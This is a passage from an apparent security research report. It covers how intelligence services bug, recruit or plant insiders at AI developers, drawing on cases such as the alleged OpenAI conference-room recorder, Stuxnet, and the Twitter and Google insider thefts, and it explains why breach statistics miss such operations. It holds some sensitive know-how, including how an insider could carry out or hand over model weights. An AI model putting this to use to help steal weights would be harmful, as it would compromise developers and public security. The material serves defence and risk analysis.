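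The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. The criminal complaint says that OpenAI's cameras had recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI found the recorder and added one, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television. The complaint also says that he had looked up meeting rooms and their calendars, and that he left a bag containing a second recorder elsewhere in the building.

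Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

It is unclear whether any state was involved. Alfozan is not charged with working for one, and prosecutors haven't said what he wanted the recordings for. But when they argued that he might flee, they described "considerable support from a foreign government". Their evidence, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026), was that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and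 son to leave the country the day after his arrest.

The defence has an innocent explanation for much of this. It says the official is a relative of Alfozan's by marriage, the family had booked its trip to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, and Alfozan was about to become a US citizen. On 24 November a judge released him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." According to the defence, prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors replied that the investigation wasn't over.

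Federal prosecutors have since asked a court to return him to custody because of his Saudi connections, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Cedar News' *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that he will stand trial in January. So far, the case is good evidence that somebody bugged a frontier developer, but only weak evidence of state involvement.

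The operation didn't need a state's resources, whoever was behind it. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, and it encrypted what it stored, but prosecutors also say that Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build such a device. This fits RAND's view that planted devices are one of the few physical methods that give even an amateur some chance of success, and an employee's badge makes them much easier to plant.

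A microphone in an executive conference room can pick up research ideas and conversations about who has access to the newest model, where the company keeps it and which security projects are running late. Prosecutors say company leaders used the room for highly confidential technical and strategic discussions and for meetings with government officials. The recordings would be very useful to an intelligence service planning to steal weights, and the thief might not be the person who planted the microphone.

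## Recruitment of human sources inside organisations

A human source can answer questions, look for a particular file, plug in a device, and warn the intelligence service when the security team becomes suspicious, whereas a hidden recorder only picks up what people say near it. But recruiting a source is slow, and anyone the service approaches may report the attempt.

### How recruitment proceeds

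Intelligence officers usually describe recruitment as a series of stages. They first look for someone who has the access they want or could get it, perhaps by searching a conference programme or a professional networking site. Then they assess what the person can reach and what might win them over, such as debt, vanity, anger at an employer or loyalty to another country. An officer or a go-between builds a relationship, often under a false identity, and makes a few harmless requests. They openly ask the person to work for the service only late in the process, if at all. After that, a handler sets tasks, arranges payment and advises the source on how to avoid getting caught.

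Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) lists his warning signs: a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. The first three are also common in ordinary Silicon Valley networking. For most of this process, the employee has done nothing wrong and the company's monitoring tools have nothing to flag.

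There are four main routes to a human source:

- **Payment or persuasion.** The service offers money, a job, flattery or a cause.
- **Coercion.** The service threatens to expose a secret or harm a relative. Soviet intelligence used photographs to blackmail John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, who then spied for about seven years.
- **Placing a candidate.** Someone who already works for the service applies for a job at the target.
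- **Volunteering.** An employee offers secrets without any approach from the service.

Payments can be small. EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026) describes a case involving two men linked to China's intelligence service and attempts to recruit US military personnel. The case included a $10,000 cash drop in 2022 and a planned payment of about $20,000 in 2025. Such sums probably wouldn't tempt a well-paid AI researcher. An intelligence service could offer far more, since RAND assumes a budget of $10 million for an OC4 operation, but it might have more success offering something a salary can't buy, such as help for a relative.

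### The engineer at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer virus that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, in an operation widely attributed to the United States and Israel. The plant's computers had no internet connection. Researchers found the virus in 2010 and studied it closely, but how it got into the plant remained a mystery for years.

Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, reported that the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, had recruited an engineer who got into an Iranian nuclear plant by posing as a mechanic. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarises the account in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which four intelligence sources confirmed. The CIA and Mossad asked the AIVD for help in 2004. The AIVD set up two companies with Iranian employees, references and a history of earlier work.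 The Iranians grew suspicious of the first company, and it never got in. The second won installation work, and the engineer entered the plant several times to collect details of its control systems. The Americans and Israelis used those details to adapt the virus used in the sabotage. Around September 2007, the engineer reportedly brought the virus in on a USB stick.

The 2019 reports had described the engineer as Iranian, but in January 2024 *de Volkskrant* named him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked for a transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian*, the AIVD recruited him in 2005, and one source said the virus had been on a water pump he installed. Ralph Langner, who analysed Stuxnet in depth, replied that a water pump can't carry a copy of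 it.

Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack, and it's unclear whether he knew what he was carrying. Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, cautions that nobody can say for certain that the AIVD took an active part. He adds that van Sabben's superiors there may not have known about the sabotage either.

In both versions, the AIVD recruited someone with technical skills who got in as a contractor. This is fairly credible, though it rests mostly on anonymous sources. The man's nationality and the device he used are much less certain. The recruitment and preparations took two or three years, and journalists revealed his role twelve years after the attack. Nothing public suggests that Iran identified him at the time. Specialists could examine the virus from 2010, but that didn't lead them to the man who reportedly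 delivered it.

### Two employees at Twitter

Saudi Arabia wanted to identify its critics on Twitter, and two of the company's employees could look up the email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed partnerships with media figures in the Middle East. According to US prosecutors, he met an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, in London in late 2014 and accepted a luxury watch that he later offered for sale at $42,000. He then looked up details of a prominent critic's account. He received at least $300,000, partly through a relative's bank account in Lebanon.

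The second employee, Ali Alzabarah, was more productive. He was an engineer who kept the site running, and his access let him look at users' details even though his work gave him no reason to. In May 2015 he met the same aide in Washington. Prosecutors say he began looking up accounts within about a week of his return and had accessed more than 6,000 by November.

Western intelligence officials reportedly warned Twitter about Alzabarah late that year. The company put him on leave in early December. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial. In 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, among other charges.

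Twitter's monitoring apparently raised no alarm during those six months, even though an engineer looked up thousands of accounts he had no reason to open. Frontier developers also employ many engineers to keep large systems running, and broad access makes that work easier. A developer can justify limiting each engineer to the systems a task requires without knowing how often states recruit engineers, because the limits also help when a hacker steals an engineer's password.

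### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

Xu Yanjun was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security. From at least 2013 he approached aviation experts at Western companies, usually through a university or scientific association that invited them to China to give a talk. The hosts paid travel costs and a fee, and an engineer might reasonably see the invitation as a professional compliment.

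In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation, a US aircraft engine maker, received such an invitation from a university in Nanjing. He gave his talk that June and met Xu, who used a false name. The FBI alerted GE in the autumn, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. Over the next few months, the FBI followed their messages as Xu moved from general questions to asking for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. GE supplied a doctored list. Xu then arranged to meet the engineer in Europe, and Belgian police arrested Xu in Brussels on 1 April 2018.

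A US jury convicted Xu in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. His approach to the GE engineer lasted about a year and seems to have produced little of value. If the FBI hadn't intervened, GE might not have noticed anything until its files were gone.

US prosecutors have also described an operation by Xu's branch that is closer to what a thief of model weights would need. In January 2014 an employee at a French engine maker's office in Suzhou allegedly infected a colleague's laptop with malware that a Chinese intelligence officer had supplied. He texted that "the horse was planted". About a month later the authorities told the company about the malware. The office's head of IT security, who was also working with the Chinese intelligence officers, allegedly warned them, and they deleted the domain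 that the malware had been using.

An investigator who had only the laptop would have found ordinary malware and could easily have recorded the case as a remote intrusion. The second recruit is just as worrying for a developer, because companies usually rely on their security staff to investigate everyone else.

In the Twitter and GE cases, the first warning came from a government rather than the company's own monitoring. This may be partly because companies keep quiet about sources they catch themselves. A company that finds an employee copying files can dismiss the employee without telling anyone, and may never learn whether a foreign service was involved.

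### A volunteer with something to sell

Detecting outsiders' approaches to staff does not help when an employee initiates the contact. Peter Williams ran a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of these tools over about three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the sanctions that followed in February 2026 on Sergey Zelenyuk and his company, which does business as Operation Zero.

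Williams was an Australian with a background in his country's intelligence service, so he would have looked unusually trustworthy in ordinary vetting. His buyer also advertised openly. No broker is known to have offered money for model weights in this way, so it is harder for a would-be seller to find a customer without contacting a foreign government directly.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft by an employee at a leading AI company involved designs and software but no model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says that between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account. The material covered the chips and software in the data centres where Google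 trains large AI models. While at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another.

According to the indictment, he copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google did not question him until December 2023, after he uploaded more files during a trip to China. It found the earlier uploads later that month, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google therefore missed the main theft for about eight months after he finished it.

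In January 2026 a jury found a former Google engineer guilty after deliberating for three hours, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. It convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Under US law, economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign state. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

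Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give the government any secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

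On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By comparison, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a California company, including designs for detecting missile launches, got 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In October the United States imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm. The law it used covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from a major theft of trade secrets, so the sanctions don't prove that the Chinese state was involved either. Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

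The Ding case proves that an employee of a leading AI company copied a large amount of confidential material for about a year without getting caught, but not that a state recruited, paid or directed him. Although he applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's city government, he seems to have been looking for customers and status. People citing the case have sometimes ignored the lack of proof that a state was directing him. Before the acquittal, Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’* reported on Senate testimony that used Ding to illustrate competition with Chinese intelligence. The judge has overturned the espionage verdict, so the case no longer counts as proven state espionage.

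The judge ruled only on the evidence at trial, so the acquittal doesn't prove that China's intelligence services had no interest in Ding. But a planner needs a positive reason to think they did. If an engineer who was disorganised and apparently had no professional help could do this, a source with a handler's advice would probably be harder to catch.

### Applicants with false identities

In a filing with the US securities regulator before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

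Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure on staff is weak evidence that it has happened. The statement about applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened, and a company can get into legal trouble for making it up. But Anthropic doesn't say how many applicants there were, which states were involved or whether any of the applicants were hired.

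Many known applicants of this kind at US technology companies have been North Koreans seeking remote work, largely to earn wages for their government. KnowBe4, a US security training company, hired one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check on a stolen identity. The new employee started loading malware as soon as the work laptop arrived, and KnowBe4's security team isolated it within about half an hour. A patient intelligence service would have told its candidate to do the job well for a year or two before loading any malware.

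In 2024, RAND's experts gave this method the lowest score for every attacker below OC4. Fake applicants have since become common enough for Anthropic to mention them, and AI has made it easier to fake photographs and interview fluently. That score may now understate an attacker's chance of getting someone hired at all, but it is probably still about right for getting someone hired into the small group of people who can access the weights.

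### Spy-catchers at AI developers

Former officials have told Congress that foreign intelligence services are interested in AI companies. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under President George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said US counterintelligence had fallen far behind because counterterrorism took so many of its resources after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, thought AI would change how investigators detect human sources. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House has told agencies to help protect AI but hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it has for quantum technology.

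The witnesses know how intelligence services choose targets, and their reasoning is sensible. However, in Defense One's account, the example of Chinese companies acquiring AI technology is distillation, which doesn't require a recruited employee. The testimony supports the view that states want human sources at frontier developers, but it provides little evidence of how many they have.

Developers' hiring suggests that they believe the warnings. According to figures Ma cites from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's hires rose from nine to 22 in a year, and Nvidia hired 16 people. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

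*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that in early 2024 OpenAI was looking for an insider risk investigator with at least three years' experience. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, who will look for threats before they cause an incident and examine suppliers. Anthropic's internal risk staff conduct sensitive interviews with employees.

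In November the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Constantin's summary adds that OpenAI keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas, and that Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers would make it harder for an employee from another area to enter a room and hide a recorder, but they would not hinder someone who works there.

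The hiring shows what these companies fear, and they may know about incidents they haven't disclosed. It is weaker evidence of how often states recruit their staff, because the same investigators also look for leaks to journalists and theft by people leaving for competitors. 虎嗅网 says OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an investigation into leaks, and doesn't suggest that a foreign state was involved.

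Executives may be the hardest people to protect. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, admitted to an affair with an executive of another company whom US officials reportedly believe China's Ministry of State Security had recruited. Nvidia's board does not think she obtained company secrets, China denies any espionage, and Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. O'Neill points out that by the time a security officer raises concerns, an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. 虎嗅网 reports that security teams usually can't overrule their executives, and gives an estimate that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of a foreign service targeting them.

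### What a source could deliver

An employee could carry two terabytes of model weights out of the building on a portable drive that fits in a pocket. Copying them at one gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes. The employee would need a machine that can read the decrypted weights and accepts an outside drive, and a well-run developer would have few such machines, if any.

A source can also help hackers copy the weights from elsewhere. Passwords are easy to pass on, although they may be useless without a second proof of identity. So is the key to an encrypted copy of the weights, since a 256-bit key is 64 hexadecimal characters and fits on a scrap of paper. Developers can prevent staff from passing on keys by keeping them in hardware that never displays them.

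Some employees can change how systems behave. An engineer might give an account more access than it needs, or exempt a server from a limit on outgoing traffic, and either change could pass for an ordinary mistake. Others can connect a device, as the employee in Suzhou allegedly did, even if they have no access to the files the service wants. So the people worth recruiting include technicians, security staff and contractors as well as the few researchers who work with the weights.

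Requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes is probably the best defence against recruited insiders, because an intelligence service then has to recruit both people, or recruit one and deceive the other. But colleagues who trust each other often approve routine requests without reading them closely.

Developers may not yet be secure enough to stop one employee acting alone. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 on security reviews that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below the third of five levels. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below RAND's SL3. SL3 is meant to stop OC3 attackers, and RAND counts lone insiders among them.

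### Suspicion by nationality

Many of the cases above involve people with ties to the country that benefited, which might lead a company to deny employees from China or Saudi Arabia access to its model weights. Critics object that this is unjust to those employees and makes the company less secure.

The injustice is well documented. The US Justice Department charged Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, with hiding his links to a Chinese university from NASA. A judge acquitted him in 2021 after finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA. His lawyer told Times Higher Education that the FBI had been under orders to look for Chinese espionage and had "concocted a crime where one did not exist" (*China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*). *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a June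 2026 congressional hearing on Chinese espionage against AI companies warned against broad anti-China measures.

US developers also depend heavily on people from abroad. In *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing on AI trade secrets, Representative Hank Johnson cites a study that found immigrants founded or co-founded 28 of the top 43 US AI companies. International students make up 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields. A developer that turned these people away would lose much of its research ability, and some of them would work for its foreign competitors instead.

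Intelligence services consider nationality and family. Xu looked for Chinese-born engineers, and a service can threaten relatives only if it can reach them. A company that ignores this leaves exposed employees to deal with the pressure alone.

An invented example shows that both sides have a point. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, 500 of whom have close family in a hostile state. Three of the 500 are human sources, as are two of the other 4,500. An employee with family there is then about 13 times as likely to be a source as one without, so the connection is informative. But 497 of the 500 are innocent, and excluding all 500 would still leave two sources in place. Van Sabben and Williams would both have passed a simple nationality test.

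Suspicion also discourages employees from reporting approaches. Suppose a service approaches ten employees, nine refuse, and each of the nine has an independent 20% chance of telling the company. The company then has about an 87% chance of hearing about at least one approach. If fear of becoming a suspect cuts each employee's chance of reporting to 5%, the company's chance falls to about 37%. The employees a foreign service is most likely to approach also have the most to fear from a suspicious employer.

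A developer can apply the same access limits and approval rules to everyone, and offer confidential help to anyone whose family comes under pressure. It can also vet people with access to the weights more closely, wherever they were born. Investigators will sometimes still have to ask about foreign contacts, and some employees will face more of these questions than others. The employees they question may be the developer's best source of warning. The FBI, for example, caught Xu with the help of the engineer he was trying to recruit.

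## Why breach statistics rarely contain these operations

Xu Yanjun's trial made his approach to the GE Aviation engineer public, but a breach database might still omit it because GE supplied only a doctored file list. Many other operations never reach court. Which operations get into the statistics depends on who collects the cases, where they look and what they count as an incident.

### Where the numbers come from

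The best-known collection of breach statistics is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, a US telecoms company, gathers anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and law enforcement agencies, and adds cases that are already public. The report covers 31,861 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon counts 22,625 of them as breaches, meaning that someone unauthorised definitely obtained data.

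Verizon converts every case into VERIS, a coding scheme that records who acted, what they did, what they did it to and what harm resulted. Of its seven categories of action, Hacking and Malware cover most remote intrusions, and Misuse covers people who abuse access the organisation gave them. Physical covers deliberate acts involving "proximity, possession, or force", and VERIS's *Threat Actions* gives tampering, snooping and local access to a device as examples. So a coder who knows about an altered router or a recruited engineer can classify the case in VERIS.

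*M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on a narrower set of cases, the attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating for its customers in 2025. Companies don't usually hire Mandiant until they suspect an attack.

Academic collections mostly start from public reports. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* comes from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a group of European universities and think tanks, and holds 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC gathers information daily from more than 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts, and people then classify each case. The University of Maryland's database works similarly. Since March 2026, it has found candidate events by searching news in more than 60 languages for keywords (Harry, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Events Database Codebook*).

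The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps a simpler timeline, *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2025). It focuses on state actions, espionage and attacks that cost more than a million dollars, and CSIS asks readers to email in missing incidents. In a 2016 version, CSIS admitted that "significance is in the eye of the beholder".

### The 2026 figures

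Verizon's latest numbers contain plenty of state activity, but not much that resembles the operations in the previous three sections.

| What Verizon recorded | Amount |
|---|---|
| Breaches involving hacking | 64% |
| Breaches involving malware | 63% |
| Breaches involving social attacks, such as deceptive emails | 21% |
| Breaches with a state-affiliated attacker, where the type of outside attacker was known | Close to 15% |
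| Breaches with espionage as a motive | 13% |
| Breaches through deliberate misuse of privileges | 766, or 3.4% |
| Breaches through lost or stolen equipment | 88, or 0.4% |

The espionage figure comes from a chart, and Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reproduces its values. The last row is the closest to a count of physical theft, but it mostly counts lost devices, since employees lose their devices about four times as often as thieves take them.

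Most human sources should appear in the misuse row. Verizon gives the motive as espionage in 4% of these breaches and convenience in 60%, as when someone emails company files home to work on them. If the 4% held for all 766 breaches, about 31 would involve espionage. But VERIS also counts it as espionage when an employee takes secrets to a competitor, so the number of employees working for a foreign intelligence service could be far lower, or zero.

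Verizon's chart of how attackers first get in is especially easy to misread because Verizon deliberately excludes insiders from it, counting only breaches that involved no error and no misuse. Among those breaches, exploited software flaws lead at 31%, followed by deceptive emails at 16% and stolen or guessed passwords at 13%. A developer deciding which ways in to guard therefore can't use these figures to judge the risk from insiders.

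Changes from year to year can mislead too. Misuse fell from nearly 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 3.4% in the 2026 edition, but actual misuse by employees probably didn't fall that much. Verizon attributes some of the fall to changes in who contributes data and in how well those contributors detect insiders. It also collected many more cases in bulk from ransomware and extortion campaigns, which lowers the share of everything else. A different sample can produce a very different figure. Fixed Intel, a news aggregator, reports that Mandiant traced 14% of the cloud intrusions it investigated to insiders.

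Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix for Verizon, warns readers not to treat these percentages as the chance of an attack. Ransomware's 48% is its share of the breaches that somebody detected and that then reached Verizon. An operation becomes a record only if somebody discovers it, recognises it as hostile and as a state's work, discloses it, and codes it under a category that fits.

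### Discovery

Remote intrusions leave traces that security staff can find. A hacker's traffic crosses monitored networks, and the same malicious file often turns up at several victims, so one discovery leads to others. An altered router may affect only one customer, who has no reason to open it, and an employee who describes a document over dinner leaves no log.

Criminals also tend to reveal their own attacks. Ransomware victims find out because the attackers demand money, and ransomware accounts for almost half of the breaches in Verizon's data. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many cases are available. The typical breach in its figures is therefore much easier to discover than the typical act of espionage.

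Mandiant measures how long intruders stay before anyone finds them. The median in 2025 was 14 days overall, but 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans working under false identities. Even 122 days is probably an underestimate, because Mandiant can time only the intrusions that somebody eventually found, which excludes an implant that is still unnoticed after six years.

Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of departing employees who had access to sensitive data, and says such reviews have caught numerous breaches in its dataset. Companies that skip them probably report fewer insiders.

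### Recognition

Even when somebody notices something odd, the likely explanation is an ordinary one. A server that restarts by itself probably has a fault, and an engineer who copies files before resigning is probably taking them to a new employer. Investigators are right to try such explanations first, but a careful intelligence service will make sure that its operation has one too. Verizon's analysts likewise assume that a unique finding is more likely to come from a problem in the data than from a real surprise.

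Breach counts can leave out incidents when it's unclear whether data was exposed, as often happens with lost equipment. Verizon recorded 525 incidents of lost or stolen assets but counted only 17% of them as breaches, compared with 82% a year earlier. It thinks the drop may be partly because victims couldn't confirm whether anyone had read the data. A company would have the same trouble with a laptop that an intelligence officer copied in a hotel room and put back.

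Investigators may also recognise an attack without learning how it began. Verizon leaves unknown values out of its percentages. Similarly, Mandiant's 11% figure for voice phishing covers only investigations in which it could identify the way in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Leaving out unknowns is reasonable, but it excludes some kinds of attack more than others. An employee may remember a deceptive phone call, whereas an implant that arrived inside a new server is one of the hardest starting points to identify, so interdictions are more likely than phone calls to be left out.

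Linking a case to a state is even harder. Twitter's logs could show that an engineer had looked up thousands of accounts, but not that he had met a Saudi aide in Washington.

### Disclosure

Most breach-reporting laws were written to address harms other than the theft of model weights. EU privacy law requires organisations to tell a regulator about most breaches of personal data within 72 hours, and US states have laws on notifying the people affected. A thief could take model weights without taking any customer records, and so without triggering either duty.

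US Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A theft of weights could well be material. But the rules define an incident as something that happens on or through the company's information systems, which probably excludes a microphone in a meeting room. The US attorney general can also delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

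Newer AI rules do mention weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to report any serious breach in which weights leave the company. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office, so a dataset built from news won't contain them unless someone makes them public.

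Companies do not have to disclose some kinds of infiltration. Verizon points out, for example, that an organisation that has accidentally hired a North Korean IT worker need not say so publicly.

Governments often have good reasons not to disclose these operations. A counterintelligence service that has identified a foreign source may prefer to watch the person, learn who else is involved and feed the source false information. A public trial could reveal how investigators found the source, and prosecutors sometimes drop charges to avoid that. Verizon counts the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency among its contributors, so some of these cases may reach its data, but Verizon says classified breaches are less likely to be included.

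Security companies also choose what to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A Tale of Two Cybers*, compared public threat reports by commercial firms with those by independent research centres. They found that the firms concentrated on sophisticated threats to prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can't pay for expensive defences. They concluded that commercial reports are partly advertising. Their research was about hacking, so it doesn't measure how many physical operations go unpublished. A frontier developer is also the kind of prominent victim that firms tend to write about, but a firm that sells network monitoring has little to gain from describing an attack its product would have missed.

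A prosecution can make an operation public without creating a breach record. Prosecutors may charge someone with acting as a foreign agent or stealing trade secrets, and they often leave the company unnamed, as they did with D'iu. A news search for cyber keywords could easily miss the trial of an engineer who carried papers out.

CSIS also keeps a list of publicly reported Chinese espionage against the United States. Only 46% of the incidents on it involved cyber espionage, and a list of cyber incidents isn't designed to collect the rest. In 10% of the incidents, the people responsible were not Chinese, and were usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. CSIS calls the list incomplete and more anecdotal than it would like, so these shares are rough.

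### Coding

VERIS can describe these operations, but it splits them across categories. A coder could file an altered router under Physical because someone tampered with it, under Malware because it contains a backdoor, or under both. VCDB, Verizon's public database of disclosed incidents, lists "Physical access" as one route for hacking and "Removable media" as one route for malware. An incident in which a recruited contractor plugs in an infected USB stick could therefore add to the malware total without adding to the physical one.

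Verizon found third parties involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Its definition of third-party involvement does not describe hardware that somebody altered on its way to the buyer, although the category sounds like the most relevant one to interdiction. It counts three situations: a flaw or backdoor in a supplier's software, a supplier that stores the victim's data, and a supplier with a connection into the victim's network.

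The datasets' inclusion rules remove more cases. Verizon accepts only confirmed incidents with enough detail, which for most cases means at least seven of 34 fields completed. EuRepoC (2023) includes a foiled operation only if the attackers got into the targeted network at some point. Both rules usefully keep out rumours, but they also exclude operations that counterintelligence officers stop early.

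Late discovery can also keep an operation out of the statistics. Verizon's main figures cover incidents from a single year, so an operation discovered four years later can appear only in the longer trends, and only if someone goes back to add it. Verizon says the volunteers who code cases for its public database, VCDB, pick them mostly at random but favor the past year. According to VCDB, they leave a case uncoded while it lacks details, and the details of a secret operation may never emerge.

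A remote campaign also produces more records than a close-access operation. In 2025 a ransomware gang used one flaw in Oracle's business software to attack more than 100 organisations, and a dataset organised by victim can list each of them separately. The GRU's close-access operation in The Hague had one target, so such a dataset would list it at most once.

### A worked example

The table below shows how the filters combine. The rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured them, and each one applies only to the operations that got through the previous filter.

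| Filter | Physical or human operation | Remote intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody discovers it | 20% | 60% |
| They recognise it as hostile and as a state's | 50% | 70% |
| Somebody discloses it | 30% | 50% |
| A coder enters it under a fitting category | 50% | 90% |
| **Records per 100 operations** | **1.5** | **18.9** |

If a state carried out 100 operations of each type, the dataset would contain about 19 remote intrusions and one or two of the others. The ratio in the dataset would be about 13 to 1, although the true ratio was 1 to 1.

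None of the four differences is extreme, but they multiply. Remote intrusions are three times as likely to pass the first filter and less than twice as likely to pass each of the others, which makes them about 12.6 times as likely to pass all four (3 × 1.4 × 1.67 × 1.8).

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rates for physical and human operations were instead 50%, 60%, 40% and 70%, the dataset would hold 8.4 records per 100 such operations, and the distortion would shrink to a little over 2 to 1. If a real dataset contained 100 remote intrusions for every physical or human operation, the true ratio would be about 8 to 1 under the first set of rates and about 44 to 1 under the second, so remote intrusions would be more common either way. Taking the 100 to 1 ratio at face value also requires an assumption, which is that both kinds of operation pass the filters at the same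 rate.

### Known cases and the datasets' rules

One test of this account is to take cases that are already public and ask whether each dataset's rules would admit them.

| Case | Verizon's annual figures | EuRepoC | CSIS timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet typewriter bugs, 1976–84 | No, too early | No, too early | No, too early |
| NSA implants in Syrian network equipment | No, public years too late | Yes | Yes |
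| GRU hotel Wi-Fi attack in Lausanne, 2016 | Yes, probably as hacking | Yes | Yes |
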